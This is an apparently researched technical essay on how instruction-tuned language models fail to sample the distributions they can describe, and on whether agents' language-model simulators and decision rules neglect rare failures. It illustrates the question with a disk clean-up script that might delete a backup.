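In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose randomly between A, with 70% probability, and B, with 30%. In 200 separate calls, the model answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected the answer. Temperature and top-p were both 1, so truncation can't explain the missing answers.

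Other requests gave similar results. When told to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, the model always answered 1. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When 42 was ruled out, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

The researchers then tried ten prompts on five distributions: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven five-way splits. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call, including one that showed the model how badly its earlier answers had missed the target and another that supplied 20 example draws. For each of the eight, the average total variation distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution at once, one as a list of 20 draws and the other as a set of probabilities, and both had an average distance of 0.03.

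One of the failed prompts described a standard procedure: choose a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it is below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly in every call on the 70/30 split, but all its "random" numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

The figure of 0.03 is weak evidence of what the model knows, because the prompt contained the target and the model could mostly copy it. A survey experiment tests knowledge better. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center polls and tried to predict how the public had answered. When they made 100 calls per question, each describing a different person for the model to imitate, the average distance from the real answers was 0.46. A single call asking for the distribution of answers reduced it to 0.22. On the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate,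 they were still closer than sampling, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

Truncation made almost no difference to the survey samples. On a subset of 13 questions, lowering top-p from 1.0 to 0.5 changed the distance from 0.489 to 0.490, presumably because there was so little variety left to cut. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls helped more, reducing the distance on the full set from 0.46 to 0.36.

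These tests did not include a risk as small as 2%. The smallest probability above zero was 5% in the sampling tests and 10% in the tests of description. The 5% answer never came up in 200 calls, though a faithful sampler would produce it about ten times. The answers in the same distribution that should have come up 30%, 15% and 10% of the time never appeared either. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can lose quite common outcomes, but it did not test whether a model can describe much rarer ones.

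The form of the description would matter for a rare outcome. GPT-4o's lists of 20 draws had nearly the same order in every call, which suggests that the model was composing a list with suitable proportions rather than drawing at random. Each entry in such a list represents 5%, so a well-proportioned list would omit a deletion that had a 2% chance of happening. Models also do poorly on much longer lists. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 stated distributions. When each number came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When all the numbers came in one response, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions. With that many draws, the test also rejects fairly small errors, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean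 that the model collapsed onto one answer.

Some newer models sample better. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer to the 70/30 request in 77% of calls, which is close to the correct 70%. When asked to choose evenly among five numbers, though, it gave its most common answer in 46% of calls instead of 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time on both tasks.

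### What post-training does to the probabilities

Jang and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions to find out where the problem comes from. The table shows the average distance from the target over the five distributions when the prompt asked for one draw.

| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
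| Mistral 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Post-training raised the average distance in every model family, although the base models weren't good samplers either. The exception was Llama on the 70/30 split, where post-training reduced the distance from 0.15 to 0.02. The developers of OLMo-2, an open model, released a version from each stage of training, and the distance rose at every stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after training on problems with checkable answers.

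A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model, so more training alone does not seem to explain the effect. The researchers also added the weight changes from Qwen2.5's post-training in steps of 25%, using the same prompt throughout. The distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them, and to 0.519 with 125% of them.

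The size of the distortion explains why a higher temperature can't repair it. Jang and colleagues measured it in nats, a logarithmic unit: a gap of *g* nats means that one token is $e^g$ times as probable as another. After the instruction to draw from the 70/30 split, A led B by 14.75 nats, or about 2.5 million to 1. The correct gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. Temperature divides the gap by *T*, so the setting that would restore the split is

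$$T = \frac{14.75}{0.85} \approx 17.$$

OpenAI's service allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which B would be sampled about once in 1,600 calls. A temperature of 17 would not help even if it were allowed, because it would flatten the probabilities across the whole vocabulary. A nonsense token 30 nats below A would have nearly a fifth of A's probability, and a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Each distribution would also need its own temperature (at least 56 for one of the five-way splits), so you would already have to know the answer to choose the right one.

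Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a partial explanation of how post-training sharpens probabilities. They suspect that the people who rate responses favour familiar wording, and they write the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$\text{reward} = u(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise},$$

where *u* is the response's real usefulness and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability for it. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, the more typical response tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for two different base models. If post-training maximizes this reward with a penalty β for departing from the base model, then among equally useful responses the new probabilities are proportional to

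$$p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

A positive α makes γ greater than 1, which affects whole texts in the same way as a temperature below 1. This can make a rare outcome rarer, or more common if success can be worded in many more ways. Mistral's post-training reportedly used no preference ratings, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

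Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *verbalized sampling*, changes the prompt. The user asks the model for, say, five responses and has it state the probability of each. The user can request responses from the full distribution or only from its tails, with every probability below 0.10.

The reasoning behind it applies to mode-seeking decoding. The most probable response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most probable response to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a set of five different jokes. Even greedy decoding then produces some variety, because all five jokes are in the same response.

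When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for American states in this way, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, the method produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more from it.

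For the clean-up script, the version of the prompt restricted to the tails in effect asks directly for rare outcomes, and the lost backup is an obvious candidate. But a model asked for five unlikely outcomes will list five, whether two or fifty deserve attention. Agreement with the training text is also a weak reason to trust the list, because people write much more about some accidents than others.

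Asking for probabilities may not help a model find many more outcomes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares a plain request for a list of all the answers with verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 93% to 87% and raised a small Llama model's from 92% to 94%. A plain list may be enough to bring up the lost backup, but the agent still needs a probability to weigh that risk.

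### Training a model to sample what it states

Developers could also make a model's samples match its statements. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried this in *Sample What You Say* with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For a coin with a stated 0.5% chance of heads, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, so poor sampling can make a rare outcome too likely as well as hide it.

Their method has the model generate a group of 64 answers to the same prompt and gives each answer *i*, with outcome $x_i$, a reward of

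$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where *q* is the stated probability of that outcome and $\hat p_{-i}$ is its share of the other 63 answers. The reward is positive if the outcome came up too rarely and negative if it came up too often. With a stated 2% chance of deletion, the only answer in the group that reports a deletion earns +0.04. If two others report it as well, each of the three gets about −0.02.

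Training lowered the coin's probability of heads to 4.1%, still eight times too high. The median distance from the target fell from 0.589 to 0.376 on five kinds of distribution not used in training, after allowing for the error that a perfect sampler would make. Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed. Verbalized sampling reduced the distance only to 0.518, because the probabilities this small model wrote out were as wrong as its draws.

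Rare outcomes are the hardest to train. Arabi and colleagues calculate that an outcome with a target of 0.1% will settle at around 1.1% if the reward shows only whether it is too common or too rare, and not by how much. Their full reward avoids this, but the model still has to sample the outcome. When all 64 answers in a group report success, they earn the same reward. The training procedure then subtracts the group's average, which reduces every reward to zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. A model that samples the deletion 2% of the time will include it in 73% of groups. If post-training has pushed that rate down to 0.1%, only 6% of groups will include it.

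The method also needs a fixed set of possible outcomes, and Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work. If someone extended the method to simulations, a model that stated a 2% risk of an outcome could produce that outcome in about 2% of its simulations. But if the stated risk were wrong, the model would learn to simulate the outcome at the wrong rate.

### Risks that don't make the list

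Under truncated decoding, a model can state a risk only if it is likely enough to mention it, which depends on how familiar the warning is. Warnings about clean-up scripts often mention lost backups, but seldom mention that a script could stop the payroll run because both jobs use the same temporary folder. Suppose the model gives "payroll" a probability of 0.5% at each point where its list of risks could name it. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 could then drop the word from every list, even if the script stops the payroll run one time in three. Truncation can therefore remove harms that people seldom warn about, whether those harms are common or rare.

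Something also has to prompt the model to produce the list. WebDreamer prompts its simulator to describe how the page will change, but not to give the chance of an accident. A reasoning model might raise the risk unprompted before it acts, but whether agents do so, and whether they then act on it, is a separate question.

Decoding can also distort the risk estimate that a model states. Suppose that after "The chance of losing the backup is about", the model gives a 50% probability to "0.1%", 30% to "1%" and 20% to "5%". Greedy decoding always produces "0.1%", and at that risk running the script is worth about +4. The probability-weighted average of the three figures is 1.35%, and at that risk running the script is worth about −8.6. An agent that uses the most probable estimate therefore runs the script, while one that averages many sampled estimates does not.

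### Are small stated probabilities accurate?

On ordinary questions about the future, strong models are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports an average gap of at most 5 percentage points between predicted and actual frequencies for such models over 1,367 real events. That's a good result for elections or sports, but a model that stated every 2% risk as 6% could still achieve it.

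Forecasts of rare events are hard to check because the events seldom happen. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by having models forecast events in computer games. They paused a city in an open-source version of SimCity, ran it forward 1,000 times with different random numbers, and counted how often each event occurred. Then 24 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, read a report on the city and gave probabilities. On 940 questions where the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did better than answering 5% every time, though more capable models overestimated by less. In a strategy game, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% for events whose true probability averaged 2%.

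Part of this overestimate comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The models saw only a written report, which leaves out much of the game's state. Suppose that half of the cities matching a report have a 1% chance of a disaster and the other half have a 9% chance. The best forecast for every city is 5%, but it will look five times too high if the researchers select only the cities with a 1% chance. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning setting available. Still, 8 of the 24 models did worse on the city questions than a simple average of the frequencies in other cities, so missing information isn't the only cause.

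Errors in this direction make an agent too cautious rather than neglectful. But the finding covers events named in the question, so it doesn't show that a model would mention them unprompted.

Many stated risks use a word such as "unlikely" instead of a number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for matching such descriptions to the real likelihood, but most of the other models did much worse. No model scored above 0.40 for describing how uncertain an estimate was.

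### Underestimating how bad it could get

Expected loss depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability, and models seem to underestimate size, the opposite of their error on probability. Lee and colleagues also asked models for a figure that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time on average. With historical data on measles in American states, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time.

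Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found something similar for cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they asked nine human experts to estimate how AI would change the damage from one type of ransomware attack on smaller companies. They put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with descriptions of five imaginary experts for it to imitate. The simulated experts' estimates of the probability that each step of an attack would succeed were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Over the whole attack, the increase in risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as that calculated from the simulated experts'.

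As the questions moved to more capable AI, the human experts' estimates spread out and put more weight on very large losses, but the simulated experts' estimates did not. In some of the other scenarios, the prompt gave a wide, lopsided range for the risk without AI, and the model often returned a narrower, more symmetrical one. This lowered the average, because much of it had come from the extreme values.

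The comparison covers only one scenario, and nobody knows the true figures, so the human experts may have been the ones who were wrong. The probabilities were also for steps in an attack, not for rare accidents. But the pattern would be a serious problem for an agent that relies on stated risks. If the model puts the chance of losing the backup at exactly 2% but the loss at 100 units instead of 1,000, running the script appears to be worth +2.9, so the agent runs it.

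## Do language-model simulators leave out failures?

Several groups have checked agents' simulators by carrying out actions and comparing the real responses with the predicted ones. How often the simulators missed failures varied a great deal with the model and the kind of failure.

Some failures can be predicted from the visible state. If an agent tries to open a file that it deleted three commands earlier, the attempt always fails. Other failures, such as a connection that drops halfway through a copy, happen by chance, at least given the information a simulator has. The lost backup also counts as a chance failure. Whether the script's search pattern matches the backup folder is a fixed fact about the server, but a simulator that hasn't been given the folder's name can at best assign the loss its 2% probability. If the agent lists the folders first, the same loss can be predicted from the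 visible state.

Truncation is a danger mainly for chance failures, because an accurate simulator gives them only a small share of the probability, which truncation can remove. When the history makes a failure certain, an accurate simulator gives nearly all its probability to texts that report it, so even greedy decoding would produce one of them. If a simulator leaves out such a failure, the model's probabilities must be wrong.

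### Better task scores from mostly wrong predictions

The best-known evidence that simulation helps agents comes from WebDreamer, the web agent that describes the result of each proposed action and scores the description. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Gu and colleagues report it completed on three benchmarks. VisualWebArena uses test websites on the researchers' own machines, while the other two use live sites.

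| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, small trained simulator | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Search that tries actions for real | 26.2 | – | – |

The search in the last row did slightly better on the test sites but took four to five times as long as WebDreamer, and it doesn't work on live sites, where it can't undo its actions. The largest gain, from 26% to 37%, is 11 tasks out of 100.

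Gu and colleagues credit the simulation, because an agent that scored the bare actions did only a little better than one without planning. But removing the simulation also removes the text that describes each action. Chen and Chen therefore kept a planner of the same design and changed only that text. Across 134 household games, the open model Qwen-27B completed 81.3% when it scored bare actions and 90.3% when it used its own simulations. The second result was about the same as when the text contained the game's true next response (88.8%). Another open model, Gemma-31B, rose from 70.9% to 76.9%.

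Accurate prediction explains little of this gain. When a simulation placed the target object somewhere the agent hadn't been and the agent went to look, the object was there only 32% of the time with Qwen-27B, though that was twice the 16% for first visits without simulation. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation mostly restates what the model already believes about an action, so the scorer doesn't have to search a long history for it. But the notes had to describe the right action, since success fell to 76.1% when the researchers shuffled them among the candidates.

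An agent can therefore do better with simulations that are mostly wrong, and a higher task score doesn't show that its simulator predicts failures. The benchmarks also don't test for harm. In the household games, a failed action returns "Nothing happens" and uses up one step, and the web benchmarks count completed tasks. An agent that completed more tasks could score higher on these benchmarks even if it occasionally wiped a disk.

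Longer simulations may make the problem worse. WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it simulated two or three steps ahead instead of one. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to propose follow-up actions that would advance the task, even if those actions weren't available on the page it had just predicted. As a result, the simulated outcomes of good and bad first actions all looked fairly promising.

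### Failures that the history makes certain

Chen and Chen also tested single decisions, where they could grade every choice exactly. They took 1,590 situations from the household games and had the agent choose among four actions in each. One was the best action according to a planning program that knew where everything was. Two were other possible actions, and the fourth was impossible in the current state, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. All figures in the table are percentages.

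| | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action chosen, no simulation | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Best action chosen, own simulations | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Best action chosen, true next responses | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Impossible actions simulated as carried out | 86 | 25 | 27 |
| The same, after a check of preconditions | 32 | 11 | 3 |

The true responses improved the choices by 8 to 11 points, so the scorers could use correct foresight. The models' own simulations changed the results by −1.2 to +0.1 points. Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as if the agent had carried them out, including 95% of attempts to put down an object it wasn't holding.

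This is clear evidence that a simulator can leave out failures, but rarity can't be the reason. A quarter of the candidate actions were impossible, and the prompt included what the game returns when an action fails.

Greedy decoding could have contributed. If Llama-8B had given failure a 40% probability every time, greedy decoding would have produced a success every time, and the model would have seemed worse at predicting failures than it was. But the scores without simulations, which greedy decoding doesn't affect, suggest that the problem was mainly in the model. In those scores, Llama-8B rated possible actions above impossible ones no more often than the reverse.

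For the two larger models, the simulations mostly repeated what the scores already reflected. Without simulation, these models chose an impossible action in only 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions. Their simulations included the failure in more than 80% of the cases where the scorer ranked the impossible action last, but in only 62% of the other cases. Gemma-31B's omissions also depended on the kind of failure. It simulated 98% of attempts to go where the agent already was as successful, but only 6% of attempts to take an absent object.

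The models predicted far fewer false successes when they first wrote one sentence on whether the action was possible. Decoding was still greedy, but false successes fell from 86% to 32% for Llama-8B and from 27% to 3% for Gemma-31B. A model can therefore identify a failure when prompted to check for it and still omit it from a plain simulation, much as it can state a risk that it wouldn't sample. With this precondition check, Llama-8B also predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked. The check hardly improved the choices, with a change of at most 1.3 points compared with no simulation.

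False successes do mislead an agent when it has no better information. In one test, Chen and Chen reversed the outcomes in the true responses, so failed actions appeared to work and successful ones appeared to fail. Qwen-27B then chose impossible actions in 12.4% of decisions, up from 3.7%. Conversely, giving Llama-8B the simulations generated by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5 points.

Newer and larger models seem to omit fewer failures. In *GLOBEBENCH*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,632 items from software, business systems, games, science and customer service. For each item, the model is given the history of an interaction and a final action, and predicts the response. The researchers executed each action to get the correct response, and counted a prediction as correct only if everything of substance in it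 was right.

All 20 models did better when the correct response was an error or a refusal. Together they were right on 53.16% of those items and on 16.16% of the items where the action succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 94% on the errors and 45% on the successes. A habit of predicting errors can't account for the difference, because the models predicted an error in only 1.21% of their answers to the items where the action succeeded. When an action really failed, they predicted success 6.58% of the time, compared with 25% to 86% for Chen and Chen's three models. (Refusals to answer, which were common among four Claude models, count in all these totals.)

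This comparison makes errors look easier to predict than they are. Error messages are short (a median of 464 characters, against 1,994 for the other responses), so they offer fewer chances for a mistake. Most of the success items also required the model to keep track of hundreds of earlier steps. When Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same template, the gap fell from 37 points to 4.57. In a regression that controlled for length and other features, it was 7.43 points, with a 95% interval from −2.38 to 17.25. These results suggest that errors were no harder to predict than successes, which is still evidence against the idea that simulators systematically leave failures out.

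The range of errors was narrow. Of the 155 error items, 89 came from one template, which replaced the name of something in the environment with a plausible name for something that didn't exist. The resulting errors, such as "file not found", are about the simplest kind of failure. Simulators had more trouble predicting the effects of limits set earlier in the history. In one game, the player had used up a crafting quota eleven turns before, and Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next item would be crafted as usual, but in the real game the crafting failed.

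Side effects are closer to the harms that matter for agents. When the action changed something it didn't name, as when a disk clean-up stops the payroll run, the models were right only 5.10% of the time, compared with 43.49% when the action changed nothing. But most of the items in the first group are very long synthetic audits that the researchers put there by design. In the 24 cases where they measured from the execution itself that an unnamed thing had changed, the models were right 51.88% of the time. On the 32 items built to test whether a change spreads to everything it should affect, they were right 38.28% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra got 26 of the 32 right. Current simulators miss many side effects, but the 5.10% figure probably reflects the difficulty of long histories more than the difficulty of side effects.

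### Failures that are rare in the training data

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *ARTIS* that simulators overlook rare failures in particular. ARTIS is a method for agents that use software tools. The agent attempts a whole task several times in simulation, evaluates each attempt, and summarizes what to do. It then carries out the task once for real.

Zeng and colleagues first tried a simpler version with Qwen3-8B as the agent. The agent completed more tasks as the number of simulated attempts increased, provided the attempts ran in a copy of the real environment. But when Qwen3-8B acted as its own simulator, it did worse than with no simulation. The researchers attribute this to rare failures with serious consequences, which they say a simulator trained for average accuracy tends to overlook.

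To correct it, they trained simulators on about 50,000 recorded tool calls and their real results, covering 524 tools. They had five models of different sizes use the tools, since weaker models make more mistakes. For errors that still didn't occur, a language model read the tool's code and generated calls designed to trigger them. They then gave each example, with tool call *a* and outcome *o*, a sampling weight

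$$w(a, o) \propto \frac{1}{\text{freq}(\text{tool}(a), \text{type}(o))},$$

where the frequency counts how often that tool produced that type of outcome. All successes count as one type, and each kind of error is a type of its own.

Suppose that of a tool's 1,000 recorded calls, 980 succeeded, 15 failed because a file was missing and 5 failed because the agent lacked permission. The weights are proportional to 1/980, 1/15 and 1/5, so each type makes up a third of the tool's training examples. Two-thirds of the examples are therefore failures, although only 2% of the calls failed.

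The table compares the simulators on a set of multi-turn tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent throughout. The last column gives the percentage of simulated responses that closely matched the real ones.

| Simulator | Tasks completed (%) | Close matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, normal training | 27.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, failure-driven training | 29.5 | 95.4 |
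| Qwen3-8B, failure-driven training | 27.0 | 94.5 |
| Copy of the real environment | 30.5 | – |

Failure-driven training raised the Llama simulator's result from 27.0% to 29.5%, close to the 30.5% with a perfect simulator. This is the only direct test of the claim about rarity, and it is weak. The gain is only five tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance. The Qwen simulator, with the same failure-driven training, did no better than the Llama simulator with normal training. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often each simulator predicted rare failures correctly, so the gain might have come from more accurate responses of any kind.

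Only about half of the untrained simulator's responses closely matched the real ones, so it must have got many ordinary successes wrong as well. Even so, the full method, which adds the summary stage, worked better with this simulator than with none. Both kinds of training used tools from the benchmark's collection, so the trained simulators' high match rates may not carry over to unfamiliar tools.

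The permission errors in the example are rare only in the sense that they make up 0.5% of the tool's calls. On each of those five calls, the error was certain because the agent lacked permission. A simulator that has learned the rule and can see the permissions should predict the error with near certainty, so truncation wouldn't remove it. If Zeng and colleagues are right, their finding therefore supports the second possible cause of neglect, a fault in the model's own distribution, rather than the suspicion about decoding.

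The weights would do something different to a chance failure. If the simulator fits the reweighted examples, its probability for outcome *o* in state *s* becomes

$$P'(o \mid a, s) = \frac{w(a, o)\,P(o \mid a, s)}{\sum_{o'} w(a, o')\,P(o' \mid a, s)}.$$

When the state makes an error certain, *P* is 1 for that error and 0 for everything else, so the weights change nothing. When the visible state leaves a 2% chance of losing the backup, and the tool's records show the same 2%, the weights are 1/98 for keeping the backup and 1/2 for losing it, and the predicted chance of loss rises to 50%. With a loss of 1,000 units, the agent would still rightly leave the disk alone. If the backup is easy to rebuild and the loss is only 40 units, running the script is worth +4.1 units but would appear to be worth −17.5. A developer who kept the original frequencies could divide the weights out again, but without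 that correction, this training makes the simulator exaggerate chance failures instead of neglecting them.

Some simulators are trained on few failures because their developers remove them. Gu and colleagues trained WebDreamer's small simulator on 3.1 million interactions with web pages, after filtering out failed interactions and potentially harmful data. Some of those failures may have been faults in the data collection instead of error pages. Still, a simulator trained mostly on successful clicks has little basis for predicting when a click will fail.

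### Failures that depend on other people

None of these tests of failure covers random outcomes. In the household games, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Saban and colleagues used a language model to screen their items and instructed it to reject any item whose answer would be a matter of chance given the visible state. The prompt for the ARTIS simulator describes it as "a deterministic environment simulator".

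A closer approach to chance is Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, a study of settings where the result of an action also depends on what other people do. One is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and then reveal them together. The rules involve no dice, but a player who doesn't know the others' orders can't be sure what will happen. If *a* stands for the agent's orders, *b* for everyone else's and *h* for the history, the probability of the next board *O* is

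$$P(O \mid h, a) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid h, a)\, P(O \mid h, a, b).$$

A simulator has to consider many possible values of *b* to get this right. Suppose an army's move fails if any of three neighbours contests the same territory, and each independently does so with a probability of 30%. Each neighbour's most probable choice is to stay out, so a simulator that fills in only those choices predicts that the move will work, although it fails 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

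Ni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of real games. It predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, and 20.8% of the time when given only one player's. In the phases where units move and fight, the accuracy with one player's orders fell to 1.8%, and no model did better than always predicting that the agent's own orders succeed and everyone else does nothing. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

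The study also found that models overestimate how often plans succeed, so a plan looks better in the simulation than it turns out to be in the game. This is the most direct evidence that simulators are too optimistic about uncertain outcomes, but it isn't evidence about rare ones, because the interference that the models failed to anticipate is common in Diplomacy. In 95% of the phases where units move and fight, the real next board differed from what it would have been if every order had succeeded.

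The second setting, the betting market Polymarket, compares predicted probabilities with real frequencies. The models predicted how a price would change over the next hour and how uncertain that change was. GPT-6 models with no training on market records overestimated the probability that the price would stay the same, and the error grew when Ni and colleagues lengthened the period. Truncation probably didn't cause this, because the probabilities came from figures the models stated, not from counting many simulated hours. A small Qwen model trained on market records matched the real frequencies over all three periods tested, so training could correct the error. Again, the models neglected the more common outcome, in this case a price change. Prices stayed the same in only about 18% of cases in the main one-hour test.

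These results suggest that the clean-up agent's simulator may predict too often that nothing unexpected happens, whether the unexpected event is likely or not. The 2% loss would then be too rare even in untruncated simulations. But when Lee and colleagues asked models about named rare events in SimCity, the models overestimated how likely the events were. A simulator has to generate the event without being given its name, which may explain the difference.

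### Accurate simulators that agents ignore

Even a simulator that never omits a failure helps only if the agent consults it and interprets the result correctly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* ruled out simulator errors by giving agents an exact copy of their environment, where they could try any action before taking it. The researchers tested nine models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5, the newest, on tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes through a maze.

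GPT-5 used the copy at least once in only 21% of tasks, and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, yet its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Of the nine models, six did worse on average with the copy available, one did the same, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one or two points. GPT-5's largest gain was on the frozen lake, where it rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, results got even worse.

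Many failures came from agents that kept replanning without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate one action to confirm a guess instead of comparing several. An agent that works this way would miss a danger in any alternative it didn't simulate, however good the simulator. More use of the simulator was associated with less success, but this doesn't show that the simulator was the cause, since an agent is likely to consult it more often when it is already stuck.

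Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit. Giving a perfect simulator to an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score from 11.0% to 6.5%, because the model was poor at evaluating and revising its attempts. All these models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, and the newest may use a simulator more effectively. Still, the results show that an agent can overlook a failure even when the decoding and the simulator's probabilities are sound.

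### How the simulators decoded their predictions

Most of the language-model simulators with known settings used decoding that would leave out chance failures. The last column of the table gives the largest probability of failure that the settings would reduce to zero or nearly zero, assuming that a single token determines success or failure.

| Simulator | Decoding | Failure hidden up to |
|---|---|---|
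| Chen and Chen's three models | greedy | just under 50% |
| ARTIS | temperature 0.01 | about 49% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, in Saban and colleagues' test | temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | about 14% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, in the same test | temperature 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 5% |

Zeng and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the model that chooses actions and 0.01 for the others, which presumably include the simulator. A temperature of 0.01 raises the odds to the hundredth power, so a failure with a probability of 49% would occur less than 2% of the time. For Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate environments, the temperature of 0.6 first increases the likelier token's share, and top-p then removes failures that would have remained at a temperature of 1. Both Qwen models in the table reasoned before answering, so they may have settled on an outcome during the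 reasoning, where the possible continuations could be quite different. Gu and colleagues average WebDreamer's scores over several simulations, which implies some randomness, but they don't give the simulator's settings.

These settings are sensible for the tests the researchers ran, because each action had one correct response, which an accurate simulator should produce every time. The same settings would cause problems in an agent whose actions can fail by chance. None of the four simulators in the table would ever produce a loss that has a 2% chance of occurring and depends on a single token, even if their probabilities were perfect.

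None of these studies varied a simulator's decoding and counted how often it predicted a rare harm, which would test the suspicion directly. Lee and colleagues' SimCity games would suit this experiment because the true frequency of each event is known. A researcher could have a model narrate what happens next in a city instead of asking it for probabilities, 1,000 times with unmodified sampling and 1,000 times with top-p at 0.95. If a disaster had a true probability of 2%, about 20 disasters in the first set and none in the second would mean that truncation had removed them. One or two in the first set would mean that the model's own probabilities were too low, and 20 in both would mean that neither the model nor the decoding was leaving disasters out.

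## Do language models underweight rare outcomes when they choose?

Even if the simulations include the lost backup, the agent still has to give that loss enough weight. A model that reads eleven accounts of running the script might discount the one that ends badly. Psychologists and economists use small gambles to study how outcomes are weighted, and several groups have now given such gambles to language models.

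### Described and experienced odds

Given a choice between losing $5 for certain and a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000, most people accept the $5 loss. When the same amounts are gains, most prefer the gamble. The two options have the same average in each case, so people behave as if 0.1% were a larger chance than it is. This helps to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, accounts for such choices by replacing each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*). One common formula is

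$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Small probabilities get too much weight when γ is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. At γ = 0.8, a 2% chance counts as about 4.2%, and at γ = 1.2, it counts as about 0.9%.

People who learn the odds from experience tend to make the opposite mistake. In a typical experiment, participants choose between two options many times and see the payoffs but not the probabilities. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) explain in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* that people then choose as if rare events had less weight than they deserve. Psychologists call the difference the description–experience gap. Part of the gap can come from luck, since someone who has run the clean-up script 20 times has a 67% chance of never having lost the backup.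 But people also underweight rare events they have seen several times.

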